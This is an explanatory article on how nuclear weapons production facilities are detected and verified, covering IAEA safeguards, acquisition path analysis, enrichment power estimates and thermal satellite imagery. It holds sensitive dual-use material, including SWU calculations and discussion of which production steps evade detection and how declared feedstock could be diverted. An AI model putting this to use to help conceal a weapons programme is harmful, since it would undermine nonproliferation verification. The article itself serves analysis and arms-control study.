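# Observable signatures of weapons production facilities and their role in verification

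## What weapons production leaves behind and who looks for it

The observable signatures of a weapons production facility are the physical and documentary traces of its work that an outsider could observe. A plant that makes nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or the missiles and drones that might deliver them, occupies buildings, uses electricity, gives off heat and waste, and has to buy supplies. Some of this shows up in satellite photographs, in air and dust, or in trade records. Verification, which means checking whether a state is keeping its promise not to make such weapons, relies heavily on these traces because a state that breaks the promise is unlikely to report it.

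Few signatures are conclusive on their own. An indicator is an observation that raises the probability of a given activity, and analysts grade indicators by how specific they are to that activity. A heavy power line could serve a uranium plant or a cold-storage warehouse, while a speck of nearly pure uranium-235 in the dust points to little other than a uranium plant. Two numbers describe how well a detection method performs: its detection probability, the chance that it flags a real plant, and its false-alarm rate, the chance that it flags a harmless one. Neither means much without the other, because a method that flagged every site would find every real plant but also flag every harmless one.

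### Why the search concentrates on production

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which here means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The rest of the work takes skill and patience but little space. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, said in MIT News' *Explained* that a state with enough material could assemble a weapon in an office building or even a big kitchen. *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, a 2005 study by the US National Academies, states slightly more cautiously that almost any large building would do if the state accepted lower standards of safety and security. Many of the conspicuous features of existing assembly plants, such as the blast-resistant cells at the Pantex plant in Texas, are there to protect people from accidents.

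Finished weapons are even harder to find. A building the size of a house could hold hundreds of them, and the National Academies estimate that instruments can detect their radiation only from roughly 100 metres away or less, even without shielding.

*Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1993 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, ranked making the fissile material as the greatest single obstacle for most countries in cost, resources and risk of discovery. The cheapest open route to one bomb a year would have cost about $200 million at the time, and a larger secret programme 10 to 50 times as much, with no assurance of success or of staying hidden. A programme also needs many people, any of whom could reveal it. South Africa's secret weapons programme, which built six bombs, reportedly employed about 1,000 people over its life, and thousands more probably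 worked in the mines and uranium plants that supplied it.

The law is another reason to look for production. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), all members except five recognised nuclear powers have renounced nuclear weapons and must place their peaceful nuclear work under inspection. A hidden plant handling nuclear material in one of the other member countries would probably be a sign of a weapons programme, whatever its owners said about it. The main exception is military uses that the treaty allows, such as submarine propulsion. Production is the best place to look, but a search can still miss a programme. The Office of Technology Assessment conceded that a large part of Iraq's programme had escaped notice before 1991.

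The usual measure of how much production matters is the significant quantity, the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) planning figure for roughly one bomb's worth of material. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines it as the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. The figure allows for losses in manufacture and is not a physical minimum. The National Academies noted that experienced weapon states could make more than one weapon from a significant quantity.

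### The two routes to fissile material

Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the only one of the two that can sustain a chain reaction. Miners dig the ore, and mills concentrate it into an oxide powder called yellowcake. A conversion plant then turns the yellowcake into uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants process. Modern enrichment plants use gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the isotopes by their slight difference in weight. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so engineers link many of them in a cascade, in which each stage passes its slightly richer gas to the next. Fuel for most power reactors contains 3 to 5 percent uranium-235. The IAEA classifies uranium with 20 percent or more as highly enriched, and weapon designers typically want around 90 percent.

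Enrichment work is measured in separative work units (SWU). A job takes more SWU if the plant makes more product, enriches it further, or leaves less uranium-235 in the waste. Analysts rate plants in SWU per year, which lets them compare a hall full of weak machines with a smaller hall of strong ones. In a National Academies example, 1,000 kg of natural uranium yields 4 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent and 996 kg of depleted waste. At that rate, one significant quantity takes about seven tons of natural uranium.

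Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so states make it in reactors. When uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs a neutron, it decays in two steps into plutonium-239. Some reactors run on natural uranium, so a state can make plutonium without enriching uranium. The used fuel is intensely radioactive and contains mostly uranium, along with fission products (the fragments of split atoms) and a little plutonium. To recover the plutonium, workers reprocess the fuel, dissolving it and separating the plutonium chemically by remote control behind heavy shielding. Ordinary power reactors also make plutonium, but according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), every country then known to have produced a plutonium explosive had chosen to build a reactor mainly for that purpose.

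Plutonium production is much easier to detect than centrifuge enrichment. The National Academies estimated what a secret programme would need to make ten significant quantities a year. Either route would consume 40 to 80 tons of natural uranium annually. The plutonium route would need a reactor that releases about 250 megawatts of heat into its surroundings, as much as a small city. A centrifuge plant making enough material for the same number of bombs would need about 10,000 machines on about 10,000 square metres of floor, and would draw about 300 kilowatts, as many large commercial buildings do. Gaseous diffusion, the older enrichment method, needed enormous buildings and vast amounts of power, so analysts could hardly overlook it. Centrifuges account for most of the difficulty in finding hidden nuclear plants today.

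Producing other weapons leaves less evidence for outsiders to find. Ballistic missiles are a partial exception, because a state that develops them has to test-fly them in the open. Ordinary chemical plants can make many of the ingredients of nerve agents, and the pharmaceutical industry also uses nearly all the equipment for growing germs. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, an unsafeguarded nuclear plant in an NPT state may be enough to show intent, while a capable chemical plant shows only that its owners could make weapons.

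### Watching, judging and searching

Verification can mean monitoring a known plant, assessing a suspicious one, or searching a country for one that nobody has located. People who ask whether verification works often conflate these tasks, but a method can be excellent at one and nearly useless at another.

Most known plants are declared, meaning that the state has reported them to the IAEA. An undeclared plant is one that the state should have reported but did not. IAEA safeguards are the inspections, measurements and analysis that the agency uses to check states' nuclear declarations, and they have traditionally focused on declared plants. Inspectors have the design drawings and the operator's records. They measure the material, compare the results with the records, and leave seals and cameras in place between visits. The National Academies concluded that these safeguards should detect any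 significant diversion from a declared site.

That confidence lasts only as long as inspectors have access. The IAEA estimated in its June report on Iran, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent on 13 June 2025, when Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. By uranium-235 content, that is between ten and eleven significant quantities. Inspectors had verified nearly all of it. A year later, they could not state the stockpile's size or location, and the Bushehr power station was the only declared facility they had been able to visit during the reporting period.

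When a plant's location is known but its purpose is in doubt, the strongest tool is swipe sampling, in which an inspector wipes dust from a surface with a cloth and a laboratory analyses it for nuclear particles. The National Academies judged it highly likely that such sampling would expose any significant undeclared enrichment or reprocessing at the site. In an early case, US intelligence had identified a building at Yongbyon in North Korea as a probable reprocessing plant, and the first IAEA inspections there, in 1992 and 1993, confirmed that the North Koreans had separated plutonium. Inspectors are often limited by access and rarely by the science, which is one reason the IAEA wants states to accept the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives it more information and access to more places.

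Searching a whole country is far harder because inspectors don't know where to swipe. One idea is wide-area sampling, or collecting air, water or soil over a region to find a plant whose location is unknown. The National Academies thought this feasible for reprocessing plants in limited regions, but concluded in 2005 that it could not reliably find secret centrifuge plants over large areas at reasonable cost.

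The third job is harder than the second because false alarms increase with the number of buildings checked. A method that wrongly flags one harmless building in a hundred is a very good test at a single suspect site. Applied to 10,000 industrial buildings, it produces about a hundred false leads, among which there may be one real plant or none. Each lead has to be investigated, which may also cause a diplomatic quarrel. If the search finds nothing, either the country has no hidden plant or the searchers missed it, an ambiguity that a clean set of swipes from one building doesn't have.

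For a state with both a full safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol, the IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful use. To do so, it must find no sign that the state has diverted declared material, no sign of undeclared work at declared sites, and no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. For 2024, the IAEA counted 137 states with both agreements in force and drew the broader conclusion for 75 of them. For another 61, it could confirm only that declared material remained in peaceful use, because it was still evaluating whether anything undeclared existed. The corresponding figures for 2025 were 75 and 63, according to the EU (2026) in a statement to the agency's board. These pending evaluations don't imply that the states have done anything wrong, but they suggest that ruling out undeclared material and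 activities across a whole country takes longer than the other two findings.

Inspectors may also have to search for a plant that has been declared. On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the IAEA arranged to visit the next day. The bombing began on the morning of 13 June, and the visit never happened. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that, seventeen months later, diplomats believe the plant is somewhere in a tunnel network at Isfahan, but the agency does not know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

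### The observers

The IAEA is the only body with a standing legal right to inspect nuclear plants across most of the world, and in 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states. It can report a violation but has no power to stop one. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, before the 1991 Gulf War the agency did not check whether a state's declaration was complete, because it assumed that national intelligence services would uncover anything secret. It now checks completeness too, and it studies commercial satellite images of places its inspectors cannot reach.

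Intelligence services work under fewer restrictions. They use their state's own satellites, sensors and intercepts, which treaties call national technical means, along with defectors, informants and agents. Kemp argued in 2018 that the most powerful insights into Iran's nuclear programme had come from traditional intelligence, not from IAEA inspections. The National Academies found that in every known case the United States had become aware of a foreign nuclear weapons effort well before it produced a device. That record is impressive, but it cannot include a programme that everyone missed. Knowing that a programme exists is also much easier than finding all its plants or estimating their output. US analysts identified China's enrichment plant at Lanzhou two years before the first Chinese test, but misjudged its capacity and starting date. Intelligence services also choose what to share,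 and other governments may doubt information they cannot check.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any treaty member can call for a challenge inspection of a suspect site in another member state, and the inspection goes ahead unless enough members vote to block it. The OPCW has many more sites to consider than the IAEA does, because civilian chemical plants outnumber nuclear facilities by hundreds to one.

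The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment discussed a verification regime for it only as a future possibility, and governments have still not negotiated one. National intelligence services do most of the monitoring, and they rely more on human sources than on sensors.

Finally, outsiders with no official standing, such as academics, journalists, exile groups and small research institutes, buy satellite images and read trade records. They cannot enter a site or take swipe samples, but they can publish what a government or an international agency would rather keep quiet. An Iranian opposition group publicly revealed the secret nuclear site at Natanz in August 2002. Outsiders also scrutinize the IAEA's work. In June 2026 the Institute for Science and International Security (2026), a private research group in Washington, complained that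 the agency's latest report on Iran gave less detail about where the enriched uranium might be than the IAEA's director had given in interviews. It also complained that the report left out other possible sites, including Fordow and two tunnel complexes near Natanz.

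## Choosing what to look for at each production step

An analyst looking for an undeclared programme starts from the production route. Each step requires certain equipment and materials and leaves certain wastes, so the analyst can list what to look for at each one. The IAEA keeps such a list, the Physical Model, and uses acquisition path analysis to decide which parts of it matter in a given country.

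### The Physical Model

The Physical Model is the IAEA's encyclopedia of the nuclear fuel cycle, and only the agency's safeguards department has access to it. The IAEA began drafting it in the late 1990s as part of the reforms that followed the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. *Integrating IAEA's Physical Model with JRC's The Big Table document search tool* (Versino, El Gebaly et al., 2013) describes how it works. Separate volumes cover mining and milling, conversion, enrichment, reactors, reprocessing and other steps. For each process, they describe specially designed equipment, dual-use equipment (which also has civilian uses), materials, training and research, emissions, and any other observable traces. IAEA staff and outside consultants grade each indicator strong, medium or weak, and occasionally less than weak.

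The grade measures only how specific an indicator is to one step. Reed and Feldman (2021), in *Reorganizing the Physical Model to Enhance Its Value*, point out two limitations. Uranium hexafluoride may rate poorly as evidence of centrifuges because other processes use it too, yet an inspector would always want to know about an unexplained cylinder of it. The grade also ignores whether a step requires the item. Manufacturers can make centrifuge rotors from maraging steel (a very strong alloy) or carbon fibre, so neither material is essential.

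This second gap matters a good deal when a search finds nothing, because how much an analyst should conclude from an item's absence depends on its necessity rather than on the specificity that makes finding it informative. A country with no trace of maraging steel, for example, could still be building centrifuges.

Reed and Feldman also found that the Physical Model focuses on industrial-scale plants in operation. A filament-winding machine, for example, is an indicator of enrichment because it can make centrifuge parts. But it would normally be in a workshop rather than the centrifuge hall, possibly long before any enrichment starts. They proposed reorganising the material by phase (before, during and after operation), which would help with small or unfinished plants.

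The main users of the IAEA's Physical Model are state evaluation groups, the IAEA teams that each assess one country. According to *The IAEA's Physical Model* (Boyer, Disser and colleagues, 2018), these groups use the model as a framework for collecting open-source information on a state's nuclear activities, capabilities and flows of material. They can also check whether the scale of what they see fits what the state has declared. Reed and Feldman note that in some languages the usual word for a reactor is closer to "pile", so searching for a literal translation of "reactor" would miss documents.

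### Acquisition path analysis

The Physical Model covers every known route, but a given state will find some much easier than others. An acquisition path is a sequence of steps by which a state could obtain one significant quantity of fissile material in metal form. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) explains that analysts work out the technically plausible paths for each state and then set a technical objective for each step, such as detecting undeclared reprocessing. The analysis does not cover making a weapon from the material. Analysts also do not judge whether the state wants a bomb, so a capable country with no interest in weapons can still have a long list of paths.

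Listner, Canty and colleagues, in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, represent the production steps as a network. Its points are forms of material, such as natural uranium or spent fuel, and its links are ways of getting from one form to the next. A state can divert material from a declared facility, misuse a declared facility, import material secretly, or process it in a hidden plant. Analysts remove the misuse links for any kind of facility the state lacks, but they keep the hidden-plant links for every state.

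Experts then score each link from 0 (very attractive to the state) to 3 (very unattractive) on technical difficulty, time and cost. The average of the three scores is the link's weight, and the lower the sum of the weights along a path, the more attractive the path. Listner and colleagues keep the unattractive paths in the analysis, since a state might choose a harder path if inspectors are watching the easy one.

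For the question of speed, the IAEA publishes estimates of how long a state would need to turn different materials into finished metal bomb components:

| Starting material | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20 percent uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

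These times are for a state that has already built and tested all the necessary plants and made the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. They leave out transport and final assembly. They are therefore better for deciding how often to inspect than for predicting when a particular country will have a bomb.

The weak point of this analysis is its estimate of the chance of detection. If the steps are independent, the chance of missing a whole path is the product of the chances of missing each step. Listner and colleagues note that analysts can estimate these chances fairly well for declared facilities but had no model for hidden plants or secret imports. The simplest of their four proposals is to use the 10 percent chance of failure from well-inspected declared facilities, though they concede that this would be almost impossible to validate. Analysts can therefore rank the paths more confidently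 than they can estimate how likely inspectors are to catch a state using one of them.

*PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) describes Pathfinder, the IAEA's newest tool for this work. The tool helps evaluation groups apply the same goals to every state, assigns a performance target to each step, and calculates the minimum frequency and intensity of safeguards work needed to meet that target. This should make the analyses more consistent, but evaluators can't tell from consistency alone how often a search would miss a hidden plant.

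### What makes a signature useful

Once analysts know which steps to look for, they must choose which signatures of those steps to pursue. The choice depends partly on how specific a signature is and partly on how strong it is relative to what is already in the environment. Kemp (2008), in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols*, gives the example of uranium in air. Ordinary rock contains about 1.7 parts per million of uranium, so dust carries it everywhere, and the uranium that leaks from a conversion plant has the same mix of isotopes. Analysts would therefore learn very little from measuring uranium atoms alone. The chemical form is more useful because uranium hexafluoride has no natural source.

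The range at which a signature can be detected determines whether the searcher has to know the location already. A satellite can detect a reactor's waste heat from orbit, but a searcher has to be close to a stored weapon to detect its radiation.

Persistence is how long a signature lasts after the plant shuts down. Heat disappears quickly, but some traces last for years. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that uranium-236, an isotope formed when uranium is used in a reactor, can contaminate an enrichment plant for many years after a single batch of reprocessed uranium passes through. The graphite in some reactors also holds a lasting record, because its impurities absorb neutrons throughout the reactor's life. The National Academies reported that measuring these impurities could give the reactor's total plutonium production to within about 2 percent.

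Finally, the choice depends on how hard the signature is to suppress. A state can reduce almost any emission, but some reductions are routine engineering and others are extremely difficult. *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016) lists simple countermeasures among the reasons nobody had deployed a robust environmental detection system, and concludes that long-term verification will have to rely on other methods.

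The table below rates each production step on these properties. A high rating always favours the searcher. The ratings are rough judgements, based mainly on descriptions by the National Academies and the Office of Technology Assessment, with Kemp's estimates used for conversion.

| Step | Specificity | Strength | Range | Persistence | Cost to suppress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining and milling | Medium: recognisable, but usually civilian | High: large outdoor works | High: visible to satellites | High: pits and waste remain | High: hard to hide at scale |
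| Conversion | High: aerosol has no natural source | Low: perhaps 10 grams a day from a small plant | Uncertain: hundreds of km in a model, unproven in practice | Low: aerosol leaves the air within weeks | Low: filters catch much of it |
| Centrifuge enrichment | High indoors, low outdoors: telltale dust in an ordinary building | Low: very little gas escapes | Low: a few km at most | High: dust stays on surfaces | Low: there is little to suppress |
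| Older enrichment methods | Medium: huge plants, but other industry also runs hot | High: the processes waste energy | High: satellites can see plant and heat | Medium: heat stops, dust stays | High: the waste is inherent |
| Reactors | Medium: distinctive, but many are civilian | High: large heat output | High: infrared satellites can see it | Medium: heat stops, traces in the core remain | High: the heat must go somewhere |
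| Reprocessing | High: krypton-85 points to spent fuel, though civilian plants emit it too | High: gas escapes as fuel dissolves | High: over 100 km in stable air | Medium: gas disperses, particles remain | High: trapping the gas takes extreme measures |
| Weapon assembly | Low: almost any large building will do | Low: few outward signs | Low: radiation fades within about 100 metres | Medium: records and witnesses remain | Low: the state need only accept more risk |

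A step with high ratings is not necessarily the best place to look. Mines and mills rate highly in nearly every column, but uranium mining is legal, and an ordinary safeguards agreement does not apply to material still in mining or ore processing. States with an Additional Protocol must give the IAEA information about their mines and mills. Even so, finding a mine is mainly a reason to trace where its uranium goes.

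### Finding a quiet step through a louder one

The most important steps on the plutonium route, running a reactor and reprocessing its spent fuel, are also easy to detect, and detecting either one can reveal the other. The National Academies thought a state might conceivably hide a reprocessing plant underground, but the state would still need an undeclared source of spent fuel, and they considered a secret production reactor practically impossible to hide.

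Enrichment is the essential step on the centrifuge route, but Kemp wrote in 2008 that there was no publicly known way to detect or identify a centrifuge plant from more than a few kilometres away. Most of the plant's pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so when one leaks, air tends to flow in. Kemp proposed looking for the conversion plant instead. It makes the uranium hexafluoride that centrifuges need and handles the gas above atmospheric pressure, so some of it leaks out.

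The product rule shows why this helps. Suppose searchers have a 95 percent chance of missing the centrifuge plant and a 50 percent chance of missing the conversion plant that feeds it. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance of missing both plants is 47.5 percent. Nearly all the improvement comes from searching for the conversion plant. In practice the gain may be smaller, because a state good at hiding one plant is probably good at hiding the other.

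The state also faces a trade-off between enrichment capacity and the amount of uranium it must convert. Kemp calculated what a plant would need to make 25 kg of 90 percent enriched uranium a year. With 7,000 SWU of enrichment capacity, it would need 3,700 kg of natural uranium. With half that capacity, it would need about 20,000 kg. A state can therefore halve the capacity of its centrifuge plant only by converting over five times as much uranium.

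There may be another opportunity for detection after enrichment, when the state has to turn the enriched gas into metal before it can make a weapon. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that enriched material could escape again at this step. The amounts are far smaller than at the conversion plant, but each particle is much stronger evidence because the uranium is enriched.

Finding a secret conversion plant is strong evidence of secret enrichment only if the state has no easier way to get uranium hexafluoride gas. Kemp assumed that inspectors already accounted for the gas at every declared production plant and knew about all imports. Without those controls, a state could feed its centrifuges from an existing supply and never build a secret conversion plant.

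### When the state already has feedstock

A state with a civilian nuclear programme may be able to skip the steps that are easiest to detect. The IAEA's 2014 document describes a state with a declared conversion plant and a declared research reactor. The state diverts uranium from the conversion plant, makes it into targets (pieces of uranium for irradiation) at a hidden workshop, irradiates them in the declared reactor, and reprocesses them at another hidden plant. It needs no secret mine or reactor. The reactor's heat does not reveal the diversion either, because a declared reactor is expected to give off heat.

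Low-enriched uranium gives a state an even bigger head start on the centrifuge route, because much of the enrichment work goes into the first few percent. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a plant fed with low-enriched uranium could make more than twice as much highly enriched uranium. In an idealised calculation, one significant quantity takes about 5,000 SWU from natural uranium but only about 1,200 SWU from uranium already at 5 percent. If the material is already uranium hexafluoride, the state doesn't need a secret conversion plant, so there is no such plant to detect with Kemp's method.

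While safeguards are working well, diverting declared feedstock may be the riskier choice for the state, because it replaces a step that searchers might see from far away with the theft of material that inspectors regularly measure. Suppose again that searchers have a 95 percent chance of missing the centrifuges. If inspectors have only a 10 percent chance of missing the diversion, the figure Listner and colleagues use for fully inspected declared facilities, the chance of missing the whole path falls to 9.5 percent.

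Inspectors also have to discover a diversion in time. The IAEA's standard inspection criteria aim to detect an abrupt diversion of unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within one month, and of low-enriched uranium within a year. Those limits are close to the agency's estimates of how long the remaining weapons work would take, and in some cases longer. A state that had already built and tested its hidden plants might therefore finish before a routine inspection revealed that material was missing. Unannounced inspections reduce that risk.

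Iran's unverified stockpile of 60 percent enriched uranium is now the most difficult case, because most of the enrichment work is already done. If Iran moved some of it to a small hidden plant, neither a search for secret conversion nor the usual accounting would likely reveal it.

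## Estimating power use and heat

Enrichment plants run on electricity, and nearly all of it leaves the building as heat. Reactors produce heat directly. An analyst who knows how much energy a process needs can estimate the power required for a suspected output, or the most a plant could produce with a measured power supply. How much this helps depends mainly on the enrichment method, because the least efficient method uses roughly fifty times as much electricity as the most efficient one to do the same enrichment work.

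### From separative work to kilowatts

Suppose a plant makes 25 kg of 90 percent enriched uranium a year. It starts from natural uranium, which contains 0.711 percent uranium-235, and its waste, called tails, contains 0.3 percent. A year's product contains 22.5 kg of uranium-235, slightly less than one significant quantity.

All the uranium-235 that goes in has to come out in either the product or the tails. This fixes the amount of feed:

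Feed = 25 × (0.9 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) ≈ 5,456 kg

The tails are the remaining 5,431 kg. The next step gives each kilogram of uranium a "value" V that depends only on x, its fraction of uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln[x / (1 − x)]

V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the uranium approaches purity in either one. It comes to 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. The separative work is the total value of what comes out minus the total value of what went in:

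Work = (25 × 1.758) + (5,431 × 5.771) − (5,456 × 4.869) ≈ 4,820 SWU

The estimate changes slightly with the tails assay. Zhang and von Hippel (2000), in *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors*, assumed tails of 0.25 percent and got 208 SWU per kilogram, or 5,200 SWU for the same 25 kg.

The analyst calculates the plant's average power by multiplying its annual separative work by the electricity used per SWU, then dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year. Gaseous diffusion plants use a great deal of electricity because their compressors pump uranium hexafluoride through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly more easily. Bernstein (2001), in *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites*, puts their electricity use at about 2,400 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per SWU.

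Zhang and von Hippel estimate that centrifuges use 100 to 300 kWh per SWU, a range from a 1980 international study. Habib (2007), in *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, considered about 1,000 machines of Pakistan's P-2 design, each producing 5 SWU a year and drawing 200 watts, which works out to 350 kWh per SWU. The National Academies' estimate of 300 kilowatts for ten significant quantities a year implies only about 50 kWh per SWU, a reasonable figure for efficient modern machines.

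| Method | kWh per SWU | Average power for 4,820 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion (Bernstein) | 2,400 | 1.3 megawatts |
| Older centrifuges (Habib) | 350 | 190 kilowatts |
| Centrifuges, 1980 range (Zhang and von Hippel) | 100–300 | 55–165 kilowatts |
| Efficient centrifuges (implied by the National Academies) | about 50 | 28 kilowatts |

Habib and the National Academies both assumed centrifuges that produce about 5 SWU a year, yet their power figures differ by a factor of seven. Habib took the 200-watt figure from a 2004 policy report and warned that such inputs might need correcting. The disagreement makes little difference to detection because both figures are small.

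Habib's plant would occupy about 500 square metres, so it would use about 400 watts per square metre. Zhang and von Hippel estimate that the average American office building uses 70 watts per square metre. The plant would draw as much power as an office building of about 2,900 square metres. By the National Academies' figures, a centrifuge hall would use only about 30 watts per square metre, less than half the office average. If Habib's plant were fed uranium already enriched to 4.4 percent, it would need only about 300 machines, which would draw 60 kilowatts.

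### Why diffusion plants stood out

Real diffusion plants were conspicuous because nobody could sensibly build a small one. Each stage enriches the gas so little that the US plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, had about 4,000 stages when it was making weapon-grade uranium. A state needs a very long chain of compressors and coolers however little it wants to produce, so it might as well build a plant that produces a lot. In theory, a plant sized for one bomb a year would need only 1.3 megawatts, which would hardly distinguish it from a factory.

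According to Zhang and von Hippel, Portsmouth drew about 2,260 megawatts at its full capacity of 8.3 million SWU a year. China's plant at Lanzhou would have needed 86 megawatts at its final capacity of about 300,000 SWU a year. At the same rate, Britain's military plant at Capenhurst would have needed 30 to 40 megawatts. Plants on this scale need their own substations, and either cooling towers or a river to carry away the heat.

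Iraq tried another power-hungry method in the 1980s, electromagnetic separation. Its machines, called calutrons, use large magnets to bend beams of uranium ions so that the two isotopes land in different places. Both the magnets and the beams need electricity continuously. That demand did not reveal the programme, even though, as the Office of Technology Assessment notes, Iraq had put prototype weapons facilities on the same sites as safeguarded civilian ones. After the 1991 war, Iraq removed the calutrons before inspectors arrived, and dust and other samples did much to expose what it had been doing. A large load is useful as evidence only if someone measures it and asks what it is for, and legitimate nuclear work at the same site already provides an explanation.

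### Reading a Soviet power grid from a magazine

The CIA asked that question about the Soviet Union and got a surprisingly good answer. Lowenhaupt describes the work in *The Decryption of a Picture*, an article in the agency's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. In August 1958 Charles Reeves, a CIA analyst who had once controlled power flows for the Boston Edison Company, found a photograph in the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk*. It showed the control room in Sverdlovsk that managed electricity for the Urals region, with a schematic of the grid covering one wall. A censor had taped over the names and meters.

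Reeves wanted to know how much power reached three atomic sites, including a gaseous diffusion plant at Verkh Neyvinsk. He began with features he could identify without labels. One panel matched a hydroelectric station near Perm, whose unusual arrangement of lines he had seen in a Soviet trade journal. Two more matched power stations where British visitors had counted five and eight generators in 1957. He worked outwards from these, using 103 references from Soviet publications, reports from returning prisoners of war, ground photographs, and pictures from balloons that had drifted across the Urals.

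The photograph showed only part of the power lines supplying the diffusion plant. A Soviet book celebrating forty years of electric power in the Urals mentioned a 102-mile line running "to Sverdlovsk" from a station at Nizhnyaya Tura. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway from Nizhnyaya Tura and found that this distance led to Verkh Neyvinsk, not Sverdlovsk.

In April 1959 he estimated that the plant was supplied with 1,000 megawatts, plus or minus 15 percent. Photographs taken by a U-2 spy plane that July suggested that his estimate was only about 10 percent too high. At the efficiency of American plants, 1,000 megawatts would support roughly 3 to 4 million separative work units a year. Estimating how many bombs the plant could supply would have required further assumptions, because the amount of separative work needed to make a given quantity of weapon-grade uranium can instead produce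 a much larger quantity of reactor fuel.

Reeves already knew roughly where the plant was, and it used so much power that the grid around it had grown to serve it. Someone looking for a hidden centrifuge plant would lack these advantages. Reeves's work also did not reveal what a site was doing. He estimated that the third site, near Nizhnyaya Tura, used up to 100 megawatts, but only the U-2 pictures showed that it made and stored nuclear weapons. Working out a plant's use of electricity and cooling water from aerial photographs could take months, partly because Soviet engineers had designed their plants differently from American ones. CIA's *Mission to Birch Woods* recalls hopes that good pictures would reveal this information quickly.

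### Hot roofs

An analyst who cannot trace the power lines can look for heat instead. Thermal satellites measure infrared radiation from the ground and convert it to temperature. Bernstein tested this method on Portsmouth, where he knew what each building was doing. He started with about 200 archived images from the American satellite Landsat-5, discarded the cloudy and corrupted ones, and chose two, from February 1991 and March 1994. Each pixel covered 120 by 120 metres, but each of the plant's three process buildings was large enough to fill eight or nine pixels.

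The roofs were 11 to 12 °C warmer than their surroundings in the first image and 18 to 22 °C warmer in the second. Wind explains much of the difference, because a steady breeze of 15 miles an hour could cool the roofs by about 15 °C. Sunshine could add 10 to 15 °C. Bernstein calculated that the machinery alone would warm the roofs by at least 5 or 6 °C on a hot day and usually by more. However, he had no image of the same buildings with the machinery off, so this part of the case depends on his heat model.

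He also tried to detect a partial shutdown. By 1994 the operators had switched off 85 to 90 percent of the stages in one building, and its roof was about 4 °C cooler than that of its busiest neighbour. Image processing could account for half of that difference, and uneven wind or roofing material for more of it, so he did not count it as a detection. He concluded that thermal images could show whether a large diffusion plant was running but were not enough for verification on their own, partly because a state can disguise the heat in several ways.

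The same satellite did not clearly detect heat from smaller plants. Zhang and von Hippel report that a 1989 image of Lanzhou showed no warm roof. The plant may have been idle, or its heat may have been below the sensor's threshold. Images of two commercial centrifuge plants, at Almelo in the Netherlands and Gronau in Germany, showed no convincing sign of heat either. Zhang and von Hippel thought Pakistan's centrifuge plant at Kahuta might occupy about 1,000 square metres or less, which would have filled at most a tenth of a pixel.

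### Reactors and their cooling water

A reactor that makes one significant quantity of plutonium a year produces about 30 megawatts of heat, according to Zhang and von Hippel. That is around 150 times the power of Habib's centrifuge plant. The operators have to remove that heat continuously to keep the fuel from melting. They can evaporate water in cooling towers, let warm water cool in a pond, or run river or sea water through the plant and discharge it.

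Satellites can photograph the water-vapour plumes from cooling towers in visible light. The plumes of large reactors are easy to see, but dry air shortens them. Zhang and von Hippel expected the plume to be difficult to see at Israel's desert reactor at Dimona, whose power they estimated at about 70 megawatts. A cooling pond needs roughly 4 square kilometres for every 1,000 megawatts. Heat is harder to detect when it is discharged into a river. A 30-megawatt reactor that warms its cooling water by 15 °C discharges about half a cubic metre a second. Diluting this 75 times leaves a rise of 0.2 °C, the limit of what the best civilian sensor of 2000 could detect. That takes a river flow of 36 cubic metres a second, and many rivers carry more.

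This qualifies the National Academies' view that a secret production reactor is practically impossible to hide. A state would still have to conceal the reactor itself, but a coarse sensor may not detect the smallest useful reactor by its heat alone. In one test, the Carnegie Endowment obtained Landsat-5 images of a 60-megawatt research reactor at Brookhaven, New York, on one day when it was running and one when it was not. The images showed no convincing thermal trace of the running reactor.

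The best recent evidence comes from Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear site. *Enhancing Understanding of Yongbyon Through Thermal Imagery*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared 29 Landsat images from 2022 to 2024 with other sources' accounts of each plant's operation. The images had pixels of about 100 metres. At the two reactors, strong heat never appeared when the reactors were reportedly off, though it was sometimes weak or absent when they were on. A strong signal is therefore good evidence that a reactor is running, but a weak one is little help in judging whether it is. The sample is small, however, and even if the reactors had been off in all 29 images, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 10 percent.

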